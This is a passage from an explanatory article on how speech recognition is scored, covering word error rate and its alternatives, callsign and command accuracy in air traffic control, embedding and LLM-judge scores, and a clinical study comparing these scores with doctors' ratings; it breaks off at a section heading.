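MER is the share of aligned positions that contain an error. WIL is 1 minus the product of two shares, the share of spoken words that the recognizer got right and the share of its output that is right. Neither score can exceed 100 percent. The table gives both for three transcripts, two of which are of the instruction "lufthansa two one four descend flight level one two zero".

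| Reference and output | WER | MER | WIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "roger" becomes "roger runway two seven" | 300% | 75% | 75% |
| The level in the Lufthansa instruction becomes "one one zero" | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| The Lufthansa instruction becomes "hansa two one four descending level one two zero" | 30% | 30% | 45.6% |

Both measures bring the first score into a sensible range, but they still give the wrong flight level a better score than the harmless errors in the last row.

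McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, reproduces an example from Morris and colleagues in which one recognizer outputs one wrong word for every word spoken and another outputs two. Both are useless, and both have an MER of 100 percent, but their WERs are 100 and 200 percent. McGuire adds that a few WERs above 100 percent can distort an average over many recordings. However, von Neumann and colleagues object that MER's upper limit restricts how many errors it can register. On the radio, a recognizer that invents two instructions from static is worse than one that invents one, but MER can be 100 percent for both.

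WIL also treats all words as equally informative. *An Information Theoretic Measure of Sequence Recognition Performance* (Morris, 2003) derives it from mutual information, which measures how much the output reveals about what the speaker said. To get a formula that needs only the error counts, Morris assumed that correct words and errors are spread evenly over the vocabulary. The formula therefore gives "level" after "flight" the same weight as each digit that follows, although "level" is almost certain there and carries little information, while the digits carry a lot.

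These alternatives to WER change the score little when insertions are rare. MER equals WER divided by 1 + I/N, so a WER of 5 percent with one insertion per 100 words gives an MER of 4.95 percent. Kuhn and Zimmermann report that WER, MER and WIL are similar for the best current systems. The similarity is clearer for MER than for WIL, which counts a substitution roughly twice. Morris conceded that WER's faults don't matter at low error rates, and that a score is of little use if other researchers can't relate it to their own results.

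### Published normalization rules

Normalization has a larger effect on current scores. Kuhn and Zimmermann scored the same transcripts in 52 languages with three full sets of normalization rules. The average WER was 43.4 percent with JiWER's rules, 39.6 percent with Whisper's and 35.7 percent with their own. Publishing the rules and the code fixes the problem, because anyone can then score a new system in the same way. The Open ASR Leaderboard does this and applies one set of English rules to every system. Those rules closely follow Whisper's, so they probably share some of the faults with numbers and units that Kacprzak and Fraś found.

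Researchers should also settle the normalization rules before the test. Van Doorn developed a normalizer by trial and error, ten recordings at a time, along with a *prompt*, a text that gives Whisper likely terms in advance. Together they cut the WER of unadapted Whisper from 42.27 to 9.73 percent on a small subset of ATCO2, but the WER on the full set of 113 test clips was 24.03 percent.

### Testing whether a difference is real

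A lower WER may be due to chance, and researchers have several ways to check. *SpliceOut* (2021), a paper on training recognizers with altered audio, describes one called the bootstrap. The software records the correct words and each kind of error for every sentence. It then draws sentences at random, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original test set, and computes the WER. It does this 1,000 times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the score is.

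Researchers compare two systems with paired tests. Much of the variation comes from some recordings being harder than others, and comparing the systems on the same speech removes it. *SpliceOut* uses the paired test in NIST's scoring software, which divides the test speech into segments and checks whether the average difference in errors per segment is larger than chance would explain. *Whisper-LM* (2025) applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to differences between whole datasets' results and between single sentences' results. This test ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of wins and losses.

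These tests can overstate certainty when recordings are related. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, point out that errors on utterances from the same speaker may be correlated, in which case the ordinary bootstrap fails. Their method resamples whole blocks of utterances, such as everything one speaker said. This matters for radio traffic, where one controller may account for half of a recording. For the same reason, van Doorn's 3.88 percent is weak evidence about new speakers in general, since that test had only two.

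Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined the October 2025 version of the Open ASR Leaderboard. The top two systems were 0.11 percentage points apart. Of the 190 pairs among the top 20, fewer than 9 percent differed significantly on a Wilcoxon test across datasets. With only eight datasets, a two-sided test at the usual 5 percent level requires one system to win on at least six and lose the others only narrowly. Many of the remaining pairs may therefore differ in ways that a test on single utterances would detect. But Oh also found that 46 percent of the pairs failed at least one of three lenient checks, such as whether the ranking stays the same when any single dataset is removed. A lead of a tenth of a point on such a leaderboard is weak evidence that one system is better.

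### A first score

None of these repairs answers the main objection, which is that WER counts all words alike. The usual reply is that WER should be the first score, not the only one. Von Neumann and colleagues distinguish between ranking systems against each other, which needs a general score that is hard to game, and analysing one system, which needs more specific scores. Srivastav and colleagues also accept that WER alone is not enough.

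Van Doorn takes a similar view of air traffic control. Transcribing recordings for an incident investigation needs only a fairly low WER, and the 2023 model was already good enough for it. For a system that warns controllers of dangerous instructions in real time, recognizing callsigns and commands matters far more than a low WER. Extra scores may not require a separate test. Kuhn and Zimmermann's program keeps labels attached to the words during alignment, so it can report accuracy separately for categories such as proper names, though someone still has to supply the labels.

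In practice, the second score is often missing. The leaderboard's other main column is speed, and van Doorn left callsigns and commands to future work. Wee and colleagues suggest that other measures may suit short transmissions better, but they report only WER. For each model, they also kept the version with the lowest WER on a validation set, so they would have discarded a version that recognized more callsigns at a slightly higher WER. Using WER first is therefore safe only if a lower WER usually comes with fewer dangerous errors.

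## The case for scoring callsigns, numbers and whole instructions

WER gives only a rough indication of how many callsigns and flight levels a recognizer gets wrong. Some researchers therefore count these errors directly by scoring each kind of critical field separately, and others score whole instructions. Both approaches take more work than WER because someone has to decide what counts as a field and when a field is right, and those decisions change the score.

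### A recipe for field accuracy

*Field accuracy* is the share of critical fields of one kind that the recognizer got entirely right. Park and Yang measured it at Daytona Beach in four steps:

1. They marked the critical fields in each reference transcript. They used nine kinds, including callsign, runway, taxiway, heading and frequency, and also some without a number, such as the type of clearance.
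2. They normalized the values in both texts.
3. They checked whether the recognizer's output contained the same value. They didn't fill gaps from earlier transmissions, standard phrases, knowledge of the airport or surveillance data.
4. For each kind of field, they divided the number that came through intact by the number in the references.

The last step scores each kind of field separately because a pooled score hides the differences between them. Park and Yang's locally trained model preserved 66 percent of all fields, but only 46 percent of the handoffs to another controller and 88 percent of the frequencies. The test had only eight frequencies, so one more error would have lowered that score by 12.5 points. Field scores are therefore hard to interpret without the number of cases.

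Researchers outside aviation use the same idea. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) reports an *entity error rate* for items such as medical terms and personal names. It is the share of these items in the reference transcript that the recognizer got wrong, counting an item as wrong if any word in it is wrong.

One way for a scoring program to check a field is to align the hypothesis with the reference word by word, as for WER, and look at the hypothesis words aligned with the marked field. This needs no extra software, but it can miss added digits. If the controller says "lufthansa two one four" and the recognizer writes "lufthansa two one four five", all four reference words are correct and the "five" is an insertion after the field. The program has to count insertions at the edge of a field as part of it, or it will accept the callsign of another flight.

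The other way is to extract callsigns and values from the hypothesis with software and compare them with the reference values. This catches the extra digit, but the software makes its own mistakes.

### Partial credit and invented values

Scorers must also decide whether to give partial credit. If a recognizer gets one digit wrong in each of ten four-word callsigns, 75 percent of the callsign words are right but none of the callsigns are. Partial credit is easier to defend for callsigns than for flight levels. "Hansa two one four" probably still identifies the Lufthansa flight, but two correct digits don't help an aircraft cleared to flight level 110 instead of 120.

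Exact matching can also be too strict, because speakers shorten callsigns. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (Chung, 2026) describes an exchange in which the controller addresses "csa six bravo charlie" and the pilot answers as "six bravo charlie". A system that checks the readback has to recognize that both callsigns refer to the same aircraft.

Field accuracy as defined above also counts only fields in the reference, so it does not penalize a recognizer for inventing values, such as a heading from static. Badrinath and Balakrishnan dealt with this by reporting two scores for callsigns. *Recall*, a form of field accuracy, is the share of callsigns in the reference that the software extracted correctly. *Precision* is the share of extracted callsigns that were correct, and it falls when the software invents one. In one test the software extracted the callsign "sierra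 three huh india lima" from an utterance whose reference had none.

When the software worked from the recognizer's output instead of human transcripts, its recall fell from 93 to 57 percent and its precision from 97 to 81 percent. For every 100 callsigns in the references, it therefore extracted about 70 from the recognizer's output, of which 57 were right and 13 were wrong or invented. It returned nothing for at least 30. Most of the failures were missing callsigns rather than false ones, which recall alone would not have shown.

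Many papers combine the two scores into the *F-measure*, or F1, which is 2PR / (P + R) for precision P and recall R. Makhoul, Kubala and colleagues (2000), in *Performance Measures For Information Extraction*, objected to this more than 20 years ago. They worked on software that fills in forms from text, and called each entry in a form a *slot*. Let C, S, D and I be the numbers of correct, substituted, missing and invented slots. The error that the F-measure implies is then

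1 − F = (S + (D + I) / 2) / (C + S + (D + I) / 2)

so missing and invented slots count only half as much as wrong ones. Makhoul and colleagues proposed the *slot error rate* instead, which is the formula for WER applied to slots:

SER = (S + D + I) / N

Here N is the number of slots in the reference. They also rejected a measure already used by the Message Understanding Conference, a series of tests for such software. That measure divides the errors by C + S + D + I, as match error rate does for words, so it also has an upper limit of 100 percent. Slot error rate gives a worse score to a system that misses every slot and invents a few than to one that outputs nothing, because the first system's user also has to deal with false information.

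The choice of measure can greatly change the result. Suppose a controller says "lufthansa two one four descend flight level one two zero", and the recognizer gets the callsign right, writes "one one zero" for the level and adds "heading two five zero". The recognizer got one of the two reference fields right and the other wrong, and it invented a third.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
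| Correct words in the two fields | 6 of 7 | 86% correct |
| Correct fields | 1 of 2 | 50% correct |
| F-measure | precision 1/3, recall 1/2 | 40% correct |
| Conference error measure | 2 / 3 | 67% error |
| Slot error rate | 2 / 2 | 100% error |

The difference is smaller for good systems. The best system in one of the conference's tests, which involved finding names in text, had a 1 − F of 3.6 percent and a slot error rate of 5.1 percent.

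The labels can also be wrong. Chung trained a language model that accepts speech to mark callsigns, commands and values, and tested the marking on 56 held-out transcripts. F1 was 95.5 percent for callsigns, 66.7 percent for commands and 67.4 percent for values. Chung attributes the low scores mainly to inconsistent labels. In one case the reference marked "at one four knots" as the value and the model marked "one four knots", which counted as an error. Another reference contains a runway 143, which can't exist because runway numbers have at most two digits. Some of the counted errors are therefore labeling faults, but these examples don't show how many. The F1 scores on the training data were all above 97 percent, so the model may also have overfitted.

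### ATCCaps and unfamiliar callsigns

Li and colleagues published ATCCaps in June 2026 specifically for testing callsign recognition. It consists of 170,385 utterances from ATCO2, a collection of real radio traffic. Nearly all of them have only a machine transcript. Li and colleagues took the callsigns of nearby aircraft from transponder data and kept a recording only if it was clear enough, lasted at least a second and had one of these callsigns in its transcript. Between 2.2 and 6.7 percent of each month's audio met these conditions.

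The separate evaluation set has 1,470 utterances with human transcripts, about 1.7 hours of speech. It contains 366 different callsigns, of which 233 also occur in the training data and 133 do not. Because the same flight numbers recur, a model can learn the common ones and guess them from a fragment. The 133 unseen callsigns test whether it can recognize the individual digits and letters.

In the published baselines, a version of Whisper Large v3 already adapted to air traffic speech had a WER of 14.85 percent on the evaluation set and 20.02 percent on a set of Czech recordings. Li and colleagues report that the remaining errors often involve long callsigns and place names, but they leave callsign and numeric accuracy to future work and give no separate results for the unfamiliar callsigns.

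They did test callsigns in another way. CLAP, a model that matches sounds with descriptions, received a recording and a callsign and had to classify whether they belonged together. It was right for 88.5 percent of the pairs, or 89.1 percent after training on extra descriptions. The reported precision and recall imply that half the pairs matched, so guessing would give 50 percent, and that the model accepted about one in seven wrong callsigns. The task is probably easier than transcription, because the wrong callsigns came from other recordings in the evaluation set and most would differ from the right one in more than a single digit. On the Czech recordings the model was right for about 77 percent of the pairs.

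Li and colleagues selected only utterances that contain a callsign for the evaluation set. The set can therefore show how often a recognizer loses or changes a callsign, but not how often it invents one in a transmission that has none.

Li and colleagues had a language model write the extra descriptions from the transcripts. Only 71 percent of the captions in the enlarged set mentioned the callsign, and only 52 percent preserved the numbers. Li and colleagues recommend relying on the transcripts and callsign labels for safety-critical work.

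### Writing an instruction in standard form

A recognizer can get the callsign and the level right and still get the instruction wrong, for example by writing "climb" for "descend". Separate scores for each field also don't show how often a whole instruction is right. If 95 percent of callsigns and 95 percent of levels are right, both are right in between 90 and 95 percent of instructions, depending on how often the two errors occur in the same instruction. In Chung's test, the model marked every callsign, command and value correctly in only 21 of the 56 transcripts.

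To score whole instructions, researchers need a standard way to write down what an instruction means. More than 20 European organizations, including air navigation services and research institutes, agreed on a set of annotation rules. *Measuring Speech Recognition And Understanding Performance in Air Traffic Control Domain*, by Helmke, Shetty and colleagues, describes the rules and extends them to what pilots say. The German Aerospace Center (DLR), where Helmke works, wrote software that turns transcripts into annotations.

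Under these rules, an utterance contains one or more instructions, and each instruction has up to six main parts. The table shows these parts for a British Airways flight that must stay at 180 knots until it is five nautical miles from landing. The full annotation is "BAW696V MAINTAIN SPEED 180 kt UNTIL 5 NM FINAL".

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Callsign | The full name of the aircraft | BAW696V |
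| Type | The kind of command, in one or two words | MAINTAIN SPEED |
| Value | The number or place, sometimes several | 180 |
| Unit | The unit of the value, such as knots or flight level | kt |
| Qualifier | A direction or limit, such as LEFT or OR_BELOW | none here |
| Condition | When the command starts or stops applying | UNTIL 5 NM FINAL |

Pilots' utterances get two more labels, one for the speaker and one that separates requests and reports from readbacks. If an utterance names an aircraft but contains nothing the rules cover, such as "okay we check thanks", the annotation is the callsign with NO_CONCEPT. If the callsign is missing or unclear, NO_CALLSIGN replaces it.

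Two very different wordings can have the same annotation. In an example from Helmke and colleagues, a controller tells Lufthansa flight DLH2BA that the radar has identified it, and gives it a level and a speed:

| Longer wording | Shorter wording | Annotation |
|---|---|---|
| "good morning" | – | none in the original rules |
| "lufthansa two bravo alfa" | "bravo alfa" | DLH2BA, repeated in each command |
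| "radar contact" | "identified" | DLH2BA INIT_RESPONSE |
| "descend flight level eight zero" | "descend level eighty" | DLH2BA DESCEND 80 FL |
| "speed two two zero knots" | "two twenty knots" | DLH2BA SPEED 220 kt |

Both versions contain the same commands, but the shorter one also gives the speed before the level. If the longer version were the reference and the shorter one the hypothesis, the WER would be 84 percent, or 74 percent after numbers were rewritten as single digits.

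When a callsign is shortened to "bravo alfa", the rules still require the annotation to give it in full. The software completes the callsign from flight plans or surveillance data, which raises a separate question about how much outside information a score should allow.

Other information comes from a file for each airport, which lists "alfa four eight" as a parking stand and "lima" in a taxi instruction as a taxiway. The annotator is not allowed to use neighbouring transmissions, however. A pilot who says "descending flight level two five zero" may be giving a readback or a report, and the words alone don't always show which, so two careful annotators can disagree.

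### Recognized, wrong and rejected commands

Helmke and colleagues treat each annotated instruction as one long word and align the extracted commands with the reference commands, separately for each aircraft. A command counts as correct only if all its parts match. Three rates follow, each divided by the number of commands in the reference:

- the *command recognition rate* is the number of correct commands;
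- the *command recognition error rate* is the number of substituted and inserted commands, which means wrong or invented ones;
- the *command rejection rate* is the number of deleted commands, which the system failed to extract.

If the software returns NO_CONCEPT or NO_CALLSIGN where the reference has a real command, this counts as a rejection, because the output contains nothing false. The program also has to sort the commands or ignore their order, because an ordinary edit distance would find two errors between the two DLH2BA versions.

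Helmke and colleagues work through an example with three aircraft and four reference commands:

| Reference | Extracted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AFR123 INIT_RESPONSE | AFR123 INIT_RESPONSE | correct |
| AFR123 TURN LEFT | AFR123 TURN RIGHT | error (substitution) |
| – | AFR123 DIRECT_TO OKG | error (insertion) |
| AUA1AB SPEED 140 kt | AUA1AB NO_CONCEPT | rejection |
| DLH123 NO_CONCEPT | DLH123 NO_CONCEPT | correct |

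Two of four commands are correct, so the recognition rate is 50 percent. The two errors give an error rate of 50 percent, and the one rejection gives a rejection rate of 25 percent. The rates add up to 125 percent because the invented instruction to fly directly to the waypoint OKG has no counterpart in the reference.

The same three rates can be computed for callsigns alone, with each callsign counted once per utterance, however many commands the utterance contains. All three callsigns in the example are right, so the *callsign recognition rate* is 100 percent, even though the turn direction for one aircraft is wrong.

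Errors are counted separately from rejections because a missing value is easier to notice than a wrong one. These systems can update the label beside each aircraft on the controller's radar screen, which controllers otherwise do by hand. In an earlier project that Helmke and colleagues cite, speech recognition cut this work to a third. If the system rejects a command, the controller sees that the label hasn't changed and enters the value. If the system extracts the wrong flight level, the label looks complete and the mistake may remain until someone checks it.

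A rejection can do harm in some uses. Software that checks readbacks for errors can't compare a command it failed to extract, so only the controller checks that readback. But a rejection doesn't raise a false alarm or confirm a wrong value.

Developers can often trade wrong commands for missing ones by making the system reject doubtful ones. Suppose one system gets 960 of 1,000 commands right, 30 wrong and rejects 10, while another gets 930 right, 5 wrong and rejects 65. The first has a higher recognition rate, 96 percent to 93, but gets six times as many commands wrong. A single rate would hide this, and so would slot error rate, which counts a missing command the same as a wrong one.

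### The extraction program and the rules

A command score depends on both the recognizer and the program that turns words into commands. Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding in Air Traffic Control*, ran DLR's software on human transcripts of 1,037 transmissions from a European airport. It extracted 97.7 percent of the commands correctly, a loss of 2.3 points. In the earlier DLR study, the loss was 5.2 points on human transcripts of operational recordings from Vienna.

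Badrinath and Balakrishnan's callsign software shows how much the program can matter. After training on 100 labelled examples, its recall on human transcripts was 34 percent, rising to 90 percent after 5,000 and 93 percent after 25,000. Scoring the human transcripts with the same program, as both groups did, at least shows the upper limit.

The score also depends on the annotation rules. The 2025 study, by DLR and the US space agency NASA, compared the European rules with a US set on ground traffic, using text only. For each US transcript, the researchers wrote an annotation under the European rules, turned it back into words, and annotated those words under the US rules. Any difference from the original US annotation was information that the European rules had lost. The researchers also ran the test in the other direction.

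In one example, an aircraft is to taxi to a de-icing pad by runway 34R. The US annotation records the de-icing. The European annotation records only the taxi to runway 34R, so a system that follows the European rules perfectly loses the reason for stopping there. Overall, the European rules lost 2.6 percent of the information about command types in US transmissions, and 4.6 percent when values and other details also had to match. The US rules lost 1.2 and 2.5 percent in European transmissions on the same two measures.

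These losses are small only because the researchers left out the worst mismatches. The US rules don't cover greetings or farewells, and they often lose the details of instructions to push back from the gate or to continue taxiing. Those four types made up about a quarter of the 2,466 European commands. In a first trial on 280 commands that included them, only 58.6 percent survived the conversion. Command recognition rates from different rule sets are therefore as hard to compare as WERs with different normalization, and differences between the rules can affect the rates more than differences between the recognizers.

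Even within one rule set, the list of command types changes the result. In the example with three aircraft, Helmke and colleagues also score the same recognizer output with INIT_RESPONSE and SPEED left out. The recognition rate and the error rate both rise from 50 to 67 percent, and the rejection rate falls from 25 percent to zero.

Greetings caused the largest such effect. People annotated the Prague and Vienna recordings in 2017 and 2019, when the rules didn't yet include greetings and farewells. Later versions of the software extract them because they may help estimate how busy a controller is. When Helmke and colleagues scored the newer software against the older annotations, every correctly recognized "good morning" was counted as an invented command. On the Prague operations-room recordings, this raised the command recognition error rate from 2.0 to 12.7 percent.

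The increase is almost entirely an artefact. It amounts to about 650 of the 6,094 commands, close to the number of greetings (488) and farewells (201) in the recordings. In simulated sessions at Prague, where controllers rarely greeted anyone, the error rate rose only from 0.5 to 1.7 percent. Helmke and colleagues' remedy is to leave out of the scoring any command type that either the reference or the software lacks, which works as long as researchers publish the list of types they scored.

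Switching greetings off also prevents a missed "good morning" from lowering the command recognition rate as much as a missed descent does, which would repeat for commands the equal weighting that makes WER misleading for words. Most other command types matter more than a greeting, but they still differ in importance and are weighted equally. An error in the name of the controller's station counts as much as an error in a flight level.

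Scoring concepts also requires labelled recordings. Badrinath and Balakrishnan considered a score based on domain-specific concepts but kept WER as their main measure, because the right list of concepts depends on the application and their recordings had no labels for them. A new application may need new labels on old recordings, while the same plain transcript can be used for any application.

### Scores that need no reference

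A system in daily use produces far more transcripts than anyone can check. Helmke and colleagues therefore propose the *unclassified word rate*, which needs neither a reference transcript nor an annotation. It is the number of words that the extraction program couldn't assign to any part of a command, divided by the number of words in the transcript. A high rate suggests that the recognizer misheard something.

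In one example, a controller told a pilot about a heavy Boeing 777 ahead and gave a speed of "two fifty or below". The recognizer produced "level four one heavy triple seven speed now two fifty". The program classified only "speed", "two" and "fifty", leaving seven of the ten words, or 70 percent, unclassified. It extracted a speed of 250 without the "or below", and the high unclassified rate was a sign that something was wrong.

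Helmke and colleagues tested the measure on pilots' transmissions from four sets of recordings in the London area:

| Recordings | Unclassified words, human transcript | Unclassified words, recognizer | Commands recognized, recognizer | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir1 | 6.9% | 8.9% | 84.2% | 6.6% |
| Dir2 | 9.0% | 12.4% | 69.1% | 11.8% |
| Dir3 | 8.6% | 9.0% | 86.6% | 5.3% |
| Dir4 | 9.6% | 10.1% | 89.1% | 5.2% |

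The correlation between the unclassified word rate and the command recognition rate was −0.85, but it comes from only four data sets and depends entirely on Dir2. Among the other three, the set with the highest unclassified word rate also had the highest command recognition rate. For controllers, whose speech the recognizer transcribed more accurately, Helmke and colleagues found no useful correlation. They describe the result as a trend that needs more data.

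The rate is hard to interpret because, as the table also shows, between 6.9 and 9.6 percent of the words were unclassified even in the human transcripts. People say things that the rules don't cover. In controllers' speech, the share was 1.2 percent for Prague and 4.3 percent for Vienna in simulations, compared with 10 and 12 percent in real operations. A high rate may therefore mean that the recognizer failed or that the speakers strayed from standard phrases. The rise from the human transcript to the recognizer's output is more informative, but measuring it requires the human transcript that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

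The unclassified word rate also can't detect a wrong digit that fits the instruction. If the recognizer writes "descend flight level one one zero" instead of "one two zero", the program can classify every word, so the rate is zero.

Badrinath and Balakrishnan propose a different score that needs no reference transcript. Their *normalized uncertainty score* is the negative logarithm of the recognizer's confidence in its transcript, divided by the number of characters. It rose with WER on their test recordings, and was higher on average for speech with unfamiliar accents and speaking rates. It can also be computed for single words, so it could flag a doubtful digit in a flight level even when the rest of the sentence is well formed, but it would miss errors the recognizer made with high confidence.

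## The case for scoring meaning with embeddings and language models

Field and command scores require deciding in advance which parts of an utterance matter. Some researchers prefer to score the whole utterance by how well the transcript preserves the speaker's meaning. Such a score would not penalize "descend level eighty" when the controller said "descend flight level eight zero", but it would heavily penalize a lost "not". Earlier scores of this kind compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a trained language model produces to represent a text. More recent ones use a large language model (LLM) to judge how much the transcript's meaning differs from the speaker's.

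### Semantic distance

Language models learn from large amounts of text to give similar embeddings to words and sentences that people use in similar ways. Kim, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Distance*, used this to score speech recognizers in three steps:

1. A language model called RoBERTa processes the reference and produces one embedding for each *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The average of these is a single list of 768 numbers, r.
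2. The same model turns the hypothesis into a list h.
3. The score is the cosine distance between the two lists, 1 − (r · h) / (|r| × |h|). It is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens.

If the speaker says "this is a cat", the transcripts "this is the cat" and "this is a cap" both have a WER of 25 percent. Their semantic distances from the spoken sentence are 0.0077 and 0.0157, so semantic distance ranks the transcript that still mentions a cat as better.

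Kim and colleagues also tested whether the distance separates transcripts with equal WER. They altered a recognizer's output to make two versions with the same number of errors, one with random wrong words and the other with mostly harmless errors, such as swapped words and added articles. They then checked how well software could still find the names of people, places and organizations.

| Transcripts | WER | Semantic distance | F1 for names |
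|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizer's own output | 7.44% | 0.0033 | 0.747 |
| Random wrong words | 7.44% | 0.0044 | 0.590 |
| Swapped words and added articles | 7.44% | 0.0028 | 0.846 |

The distance ranked all three correctly, but the altered versions were extreme cases. In another of their examples, the speaker said "she is so cute". The transcript "heat is so cute" had a distance of 0.0112, and "he is so cute" only 0.0031. A reader would notice that "heat" is wrong but could easily believe "he". Semantic distance gives a lower penalty to the mistake that is harder to spot, and a wrong digit in a flight level is also hard to spot.

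### BERTScore

Averaging a whole sentence into one list of numbers can hide a single wrong word. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), designed for machine translation and image captions, compares tokens instead. It pairs each reference token with the most similar token anywhere in the hypothesis and averages these similarities to get the recall, R. It does the same from the hypothesis to the reference to get the precision, P, and the final score is the F-measure of the two.

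Tobin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing ASR Model Quality on Disordered Speech using BERTScore*, compared BERTScore and WER with speech-language pathologists' ratings of transcripts of people with speech impairments. BERTScore agreed more closely with the ratings and was less affected than WER by contractions and other spelling differences that preserved the meaning.

Embedding scores are hard to interpret. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) points out that a cosine similarity, unlike an error rate, has no obvious meaning. Scores also bunch together near the top of the scale. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version, (score − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score of a million pairs of unrelated sentences. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change which system ranks higher.

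Pairing each token with its best match anywhere in the sentence can hide errors, particularly in digits. In the ten-word Lufthansa instruction, when the recognizer writes "one one zero" for the level "one two zero", the missing "two" can pair with the "two" in the callsign "two one four". Embeddings depend on the surrounding words, so the match isn't perfect, but if its similarity is 0.9 and every other word matches fully, R is 0.99, P is 1 and the BERTScore is 0.995.

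### Clinical BERTScore and SeMaScore

Two later scores try to correct these weaknesses. Shor, Bi and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical BERTScore*, gave medical terms extra weight:

Clinical BERTScore = k × BERTScore(medical words) + (1 − k) × BERTScore(all words)

The medical words are about 20,000 terms from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts, and the researchers added numbers because they matter in medicine. They chose k = 0.4 by comparing the score with the preferences of 18 clinicians, who compared pairs of faulty transcripts of 149 sentences about colonoscopies and picked the less useful one in each pair, or called them equal. For "Patient elects to go under Propofol sedation", one transcript changed the anaesthetic propofol to Prilosec, a heartburn drug, and the other changed "elects" to "selects".

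On questions where more than half of the clinicians agreed, Clinical BERTScore matched the majority's choice 75.9 percent of the time, against 67.2 percent for BERTScore. Only half of the questions were in the test portion, so the gap amounts to about five questions out of 58. Where more than four-fifths agreed, the scores were 87.5 and 84.4 percent, a gap of about one question.

The benchmark also provides little evidence about numbers. One transcript in each pair contained an artificial error, which Shor and colleagues planted only in rare words of at least five letters. This excludes ordinary digits. Extra weight also can't help much if the embeddings of different numbers, such as "one" and "two", are nearly the same, because the penalty for confusing them stays small.

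*SeMaScore* (Sasindran, Yelchuri and Prabhakar, 2024) combines embeddings with spelling. It splits the reference and hypothesis into matching segments, usually single words, and keeps them in order, so a digit in the flight level can't pair with one in the callsign. It multiplies each segment's similarity by 1 minus the segment's match error rate, counted in letters. The final score is the average of these products, weighted by each segment's similarity to the whole sentence.

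SeMaScore's spelling penalty catches errors that BERTScore misses. When "smoking" became "something", BERTScore gave 0.98 and SeMaScore 0.3. Two language specialists marked which transcripts of people with dysarthria, a speech disorder, had an entirely different meaning from the reference. On these transcripts, BERTScore averaged 0.9 and SeMaScore 0.68.

For digits, however, the penalty depends on spelling. "Two" and "one" have no letters in the same position, so confusing them gives that segment a score of zero. "Five" and "nine" share two letters out of four, so transcribing flight level 50 as 90 would lose only about half the credit for that word. If a wrong digit scores zero in a ten-word instruction with roughly equal weights, the whole score falls by about a tenth, the same penalty as under WER.

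### Asking a language model to judge

An *LLM judge* is a large language model that receives the reference, the transcript and instructions for rating the difference. It can take the rest of the conversation into account and explain its rating. An early example is *Exploring the Potential of Multimodal LLM with Knowledge-Intensive Multimodal ASR* (2024), in which OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted transcription errors by type, including wrong numbers, and rated their severity on three levels. Its severity ratings had a correlation above 0.93 with human ratings.

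*Beyond WER* (2026) tested 18 LLMs on 210 transcription errors that people had sorted into six categories, such as wrong names and invented content. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose the same category as people did for 83.8 percent of the errors. Its F1 was 93.1 percent for wrong names but 85.2 percent for words replaced by similar-sounding ones. The paper used the model only to diagnose errors and left its classifications out of the main results.

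A judge can also give different verdicts on the same text. In *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026), the judge decides only whether the transcript preserves the speaker's meaning. To make the verdicts more stable, the researchers swap the order of the texts and combine several rounds of judging.

### Two clinicians and 298 utterances

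The most detailed test of whether these scores reflect the consequences of errors comes from medicine. For *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) collected 298 patient utterances that a recognizer had transcribed with at least one error. Of these, 123 came from real follow-up calls after cataract surgery, made by an automated agent from Ufonia, the company where Ellis and Joselowitz work. The other 175 came from mock general-practice consultations.

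Two ophthalmologists read each utterance in both versions, along with the preceding conversation. They rated whether someone who saw only the faulty transcript would understand the patient's condition differently:

| Rating | Meaning | Example from the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change in understanding | "it's not painful, just a bit gritty" loses a few small words |
| 1 | Change with minimal clinical impact | A social smoker also appears to vape |
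| 2 | Change with significant clinical impact | "not painful, just a bit gritty" becomes "it's painful" |

The two doctors gave the same rating 79 percent of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because most utterances were harmless and two people who often answer 0 will often agree. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this with the formula (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The doctors' kappa was 0.54, which implies a chance agreement of about 54 percent. Most disagreements were between ratings 0 and 1. The doctors then discussed their differences and settled on one rating for each utterance.

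Ellis and colleagues compared these ratings with 28 automatic scores on the 278 utterances that still had an error after they removed fillers such as "um". The table gives Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for perfect agreement. The table leaves out the sign because a high value is good for some scores and bad for others.

| Family | Scores tested | Tau with clinicians' ratings |
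|---|---|---|
| Edit distance, such as WER and character error rate | 5 | 0.21 to 0.23 |
| Shared word or letter sequences, such as the translation score BLEU | 11 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Trained models, such as BERTScore and SeMaScore | 12 | 0.22 to 0.42 |

Trained models did best as a group, but BERTScore (0.23) and SeMaScore (0.22) were hardly better than WER (0.21). The highest value, 0.42, came from a model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. That task is closer to the doctors' question than measuring similarity is, because "no chest pain" and "chest pain" are similar but contradict each other.

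One patient, asked about swollen lips and a closing throat, answered "not throat" and said the lips did feel different. The recognizer wrote "not so", so the transcript no longer rules out a dangerous allergic reaction. The WER was 11.8 percent and the BERTScore 0.97. Another patient, asked about nausea, said "been feeling fine actually" and the recognizer wrote "it's sitting fine actually". That error was harmless, but the WER was 33.3 percent and the BERTScore 0.89. The dangerous transcript did better on all 28 scores. Ellis and colleagues picked this pair to illustrate the problem, so the pair doesn't show how often the problem happens.

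### How well the judge did

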